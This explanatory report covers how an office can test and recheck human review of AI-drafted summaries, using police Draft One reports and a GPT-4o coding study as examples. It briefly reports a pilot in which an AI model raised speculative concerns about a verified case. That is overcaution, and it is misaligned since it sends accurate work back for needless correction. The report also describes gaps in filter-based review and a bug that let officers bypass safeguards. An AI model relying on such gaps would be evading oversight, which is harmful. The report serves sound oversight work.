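Draft One's seeded errors are very easy to spot. In one example from Axon's guide, an international spy network turns out to be "a group of highly trained squirrels". If a department chooses to use these errors, the software inserts them and won't let the officer submit or copy the narrative until they are removed. The guide doesn't describe any record of how many the officer found unaided. An officer who tries to submit the report unread, gets an error message and then looks only for the inserted errors ends up with the same report as one who read every line.

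The Federation of American Scientists memo says that the option probably has limited value because the errors are unlike those an AI system is likely to make, but that this needs testing. It suggests injecting more realistic errors and monitoring whether officers correct them.

Many police departments don't want even the easy version. *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024) quotes Axon's chief executive as conceding that "most agencies are saying no, they wouldn't use it". In Colorado, Westword (2025) found that the Arvada and Westminster police had turned the option off and the police in Frederick and Wheat Ridge used it. These accounts don't show what share of Axon's customers use it today.

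For the licensing office, a useful seeded error would be one that an officer could find only by opening the file. The tester could change a pass to a failure, attach a genuine inspection to the wrong restaurant, or leave out the plumber's invoice.

Some of the test summaries should contain no errors. Lavinda (2026) does this in *Known Good, Known Bad*, testing an AI model's judgement of chemistry results by giving it a verified case alongside versions with mistakes. In her small pilot, the model raised speculative concerns about the verified case. People can do the same. An officer who questioned every number would catch all the false ones, but would also send accurate summaries back for correction.

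### When a seeded error escapes

If a test changes "two failed inspections" to "three" and nobody notices, the office could suspend a licence because of its own test. Draft One is meant to prevent such errors by blocking the report until the officer removes the inserted nonsense. But according to EFF, Axon told the Frederick police that a bug had let officers bypass the safeguards against submitting unread reports at least three times. EFF doesn't say whether any nonsense reached a finished report.

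The safest method is to use closed cases, with case numbers that the office's system can't release. Officers may recognise an old case and take more care than usual, so the tester should change the names and dates in both the summary and the file and put the case in the normal queue. If the office uses live cases, it needs a list of every seeded error and a clean copy of each document, and someone other than the officer being tested must remove the errors before approval.

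Secret tests can also damage trust. Officers who think management is trying to trap them may hunt for the planted mistakes, or flag everything to protect themselves. Managers should tell staff that tests take place and why, but not when. Soon after each test, they should show each officer which mistakes that officer missed. A single miss shouldn't lead to discipline, since even a careful checker misses some errors. Managers who approve documents should take the test too.

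### Rechecking work that has already passed

Besides testing reviewers with seeded errors, an organisation can independently recheck the work they approved. Someone who didn't take part in the first review picks approved claims at random and compares them with the source evidence. They should do this before seeing the first reviewer's notes, because a note saying "three failures, pages 5 to 16" could lead them to repeat the reviewer's mistake.

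The Federation of American Scientists memo gives two examples from policing. Boulder's police tried a monthly audit that compared AI-generated reports with video, which can expose false statements about what happened on camera. Oklahoma City's police compared AI-generated reports with ones written by officers. This can show whether the AI-generated reports are any worse than the ones they would replace, but an officer's report may also contain errors. The memo doesn't give the results of either comparison.

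A recheck that finds no errors can sound more reassuring than it is. Suppose the licensing office rechecks 60 claims and all of them are correct. The rule of three, a statistical shortcut for samples with no errors, gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with that result, at 95% confidence:

3 ÷ 60 = 5%.

If 5% of claims were false, the chance of drawing 60 correct ones would be 0.95⁶⁰, or just under 5%. With 200 summaries a month and four consequential claims in each, a 5% error rate would mean 40 false consequential claims a month.

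To bring the upper limit down to 1%, the office would need to check 300 claims and find no errors. At two minutes a claim, that takes ten hours instead of the two hours for 60. The calculation also assumes that the second checker finds every error in the sample. If they find only 90% of errors, the upper limit when they find none in 60 claims is about 5.6%.

Rechecking AI-drafted work also requires a list of that work. When EFF asked the police in Lafayette, Indiana, for their Draft One reports, the department replied that it could not create such a list. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office requires a disclosure at the bottom of each Draft One report. It could search for that disclosure, and found more than 3,000 reports from December 2024 to March 2025.

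Some police departments have made AI-written reports harder to find by turning off the tools that identify them. Marketplace's *Police departments are quietly disabling safeguards for AI-generated reports* (2025) describes the investigation that found this, by Tekendra Parmar for Mother Jones. FlaglerLive names Lafayette and Fort Collins, Colorado, as two of the departments. Axon's newer usage report should make it easier to draw a sample of these reports, even in a department that leaves the disclosure off.

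### Errors that never reach a reviewer

Reviewers can't find errors in material they never receive. At West Midlands Police, some of the material in the report had never passed through the force's intelligence structure, so testing how well the people there checked documents wouldn't have exposed the problem.

Automatic filters can leave a similar gap. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had the AI model GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to UK prime ministers into 21 policy topics. She compared eight set-ups of the model, which differed in details such as their instructions and examples. Each agreed with human coders about 70% of the time.

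An organisation might save effort by sending a question to a person only when the set-ups disagree, but reviewers would then never see an error that all the set-ups share. For 191 questions, all eight set-ups gave the same answer and the human coders gave a different one. These make up about half of the questions on which the standard set-up disagreed with the coders, though the coders may have been wrong about some of them.

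Another rule would refer an answer to a person whenever the model's score for it fell below 0.99. Yorke found that this would flag 0.9% of answers with one set-up and 41.0% with another, which for 1,200 questions is 11 answers or about 490. Some of the difference may come from how she extracted the scores, because in some set-ups the score could relate to a word before the final answer. No reviewers took part, so the study doesn't show how many errors people would have caught under either rule.

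Even so, someone who adjusts a prompt could accidentally cause a large drop in the number of cases that people review. The office should therefore seed errors before the filter and draw its random rechecks from all the output, including what the filter passed. It should also count how many cases reach reviewers each week and investigate sudden changes.

### How much one person can check

Suppose a licensing officer has seven hours a day for reviewing. Reading a summary takes two minutes and looking up its four consequential claims takes another eight, so the officer could check 42 summaries a day. If the officer also had to read the whole file, each case would take 58 minutes and the officer could check seven a day.

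These limits leave no time for breaks, corrections or difficult files. Reviewers may also lose attention before they run out of time, as the Claude Code testers seemed to.

The office's 200 summaries a month come to about ten each working day. One officer could do the look-ups in an hour and 40 minutes, but reading all the files as well would take nearly ten hours. If AI sped up drafting so much that the office produced 60 summaries a day, the look-ups alone would take ten hours. An officer who finished them in seven hours would spend seven minutes on each summary instead of ten, yet the approval log would look better because it would show more completed reviews.

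A manager can spot skipped checks without monitoring anyone's screen by multiplying the number of approvals by the shortest realistic time for a proper check. If the total exceeds the hours the staff worked, some of the checks didn't happen.

The same calculation helps in planning rechecks. If comparing a police report with its footage took 30 minutes, rechecking Palm Beach County's 3,000 reports would take 1,500 hours, most of a year's work for one person. A random sample of 60 would take 30 hours.

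When an office produces more than its people can check, it can add reviewers, produce less, or decide openly which claims will go unchecked. Otherwise, each officer will have to decide alone what to skip.

### What a failed test should trigger

The office should decide what counts as a failure before it runs a test, because it will be tempted to explain away a bad result afterwards. It could set a minimum share of seeded errors that the checks must catch, and count it as a failure if a recheck finds that any consequential claim is false.

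One such error in a sample of 60 suggests an error rate of about 1.7%, or 13 false consequential claims a month at this office. But the true rate could be nearly 8%, which would mean about 60 a month.

To stop the harm, the office should first hold similar documents it hasn't yet sent and recheck those it has approved since the last successful test, starting with suspensions. If a decision was based on a false claim, the office should correct the decision and tell the person affected.

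The next step is to find out why the reviewers missed the error. The Federation of American Scientists memo suggests that if a few officers repeatedly submit reports with injected errors, they may need more training, but if many do, the problem may be systemic. Officers may have too many cases, no access to the source evidence, or a new version of the AI tool that makes different mistakes. The type of error matters too, since officers who missed mostly omissions probably need more time with the file.

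The office should then make the change and repeat the test with new errors before it returns to normal volumes. If officers still can't catch enough errors in the time they have, the office should produce fewer AI summaries or go back to having people write them.
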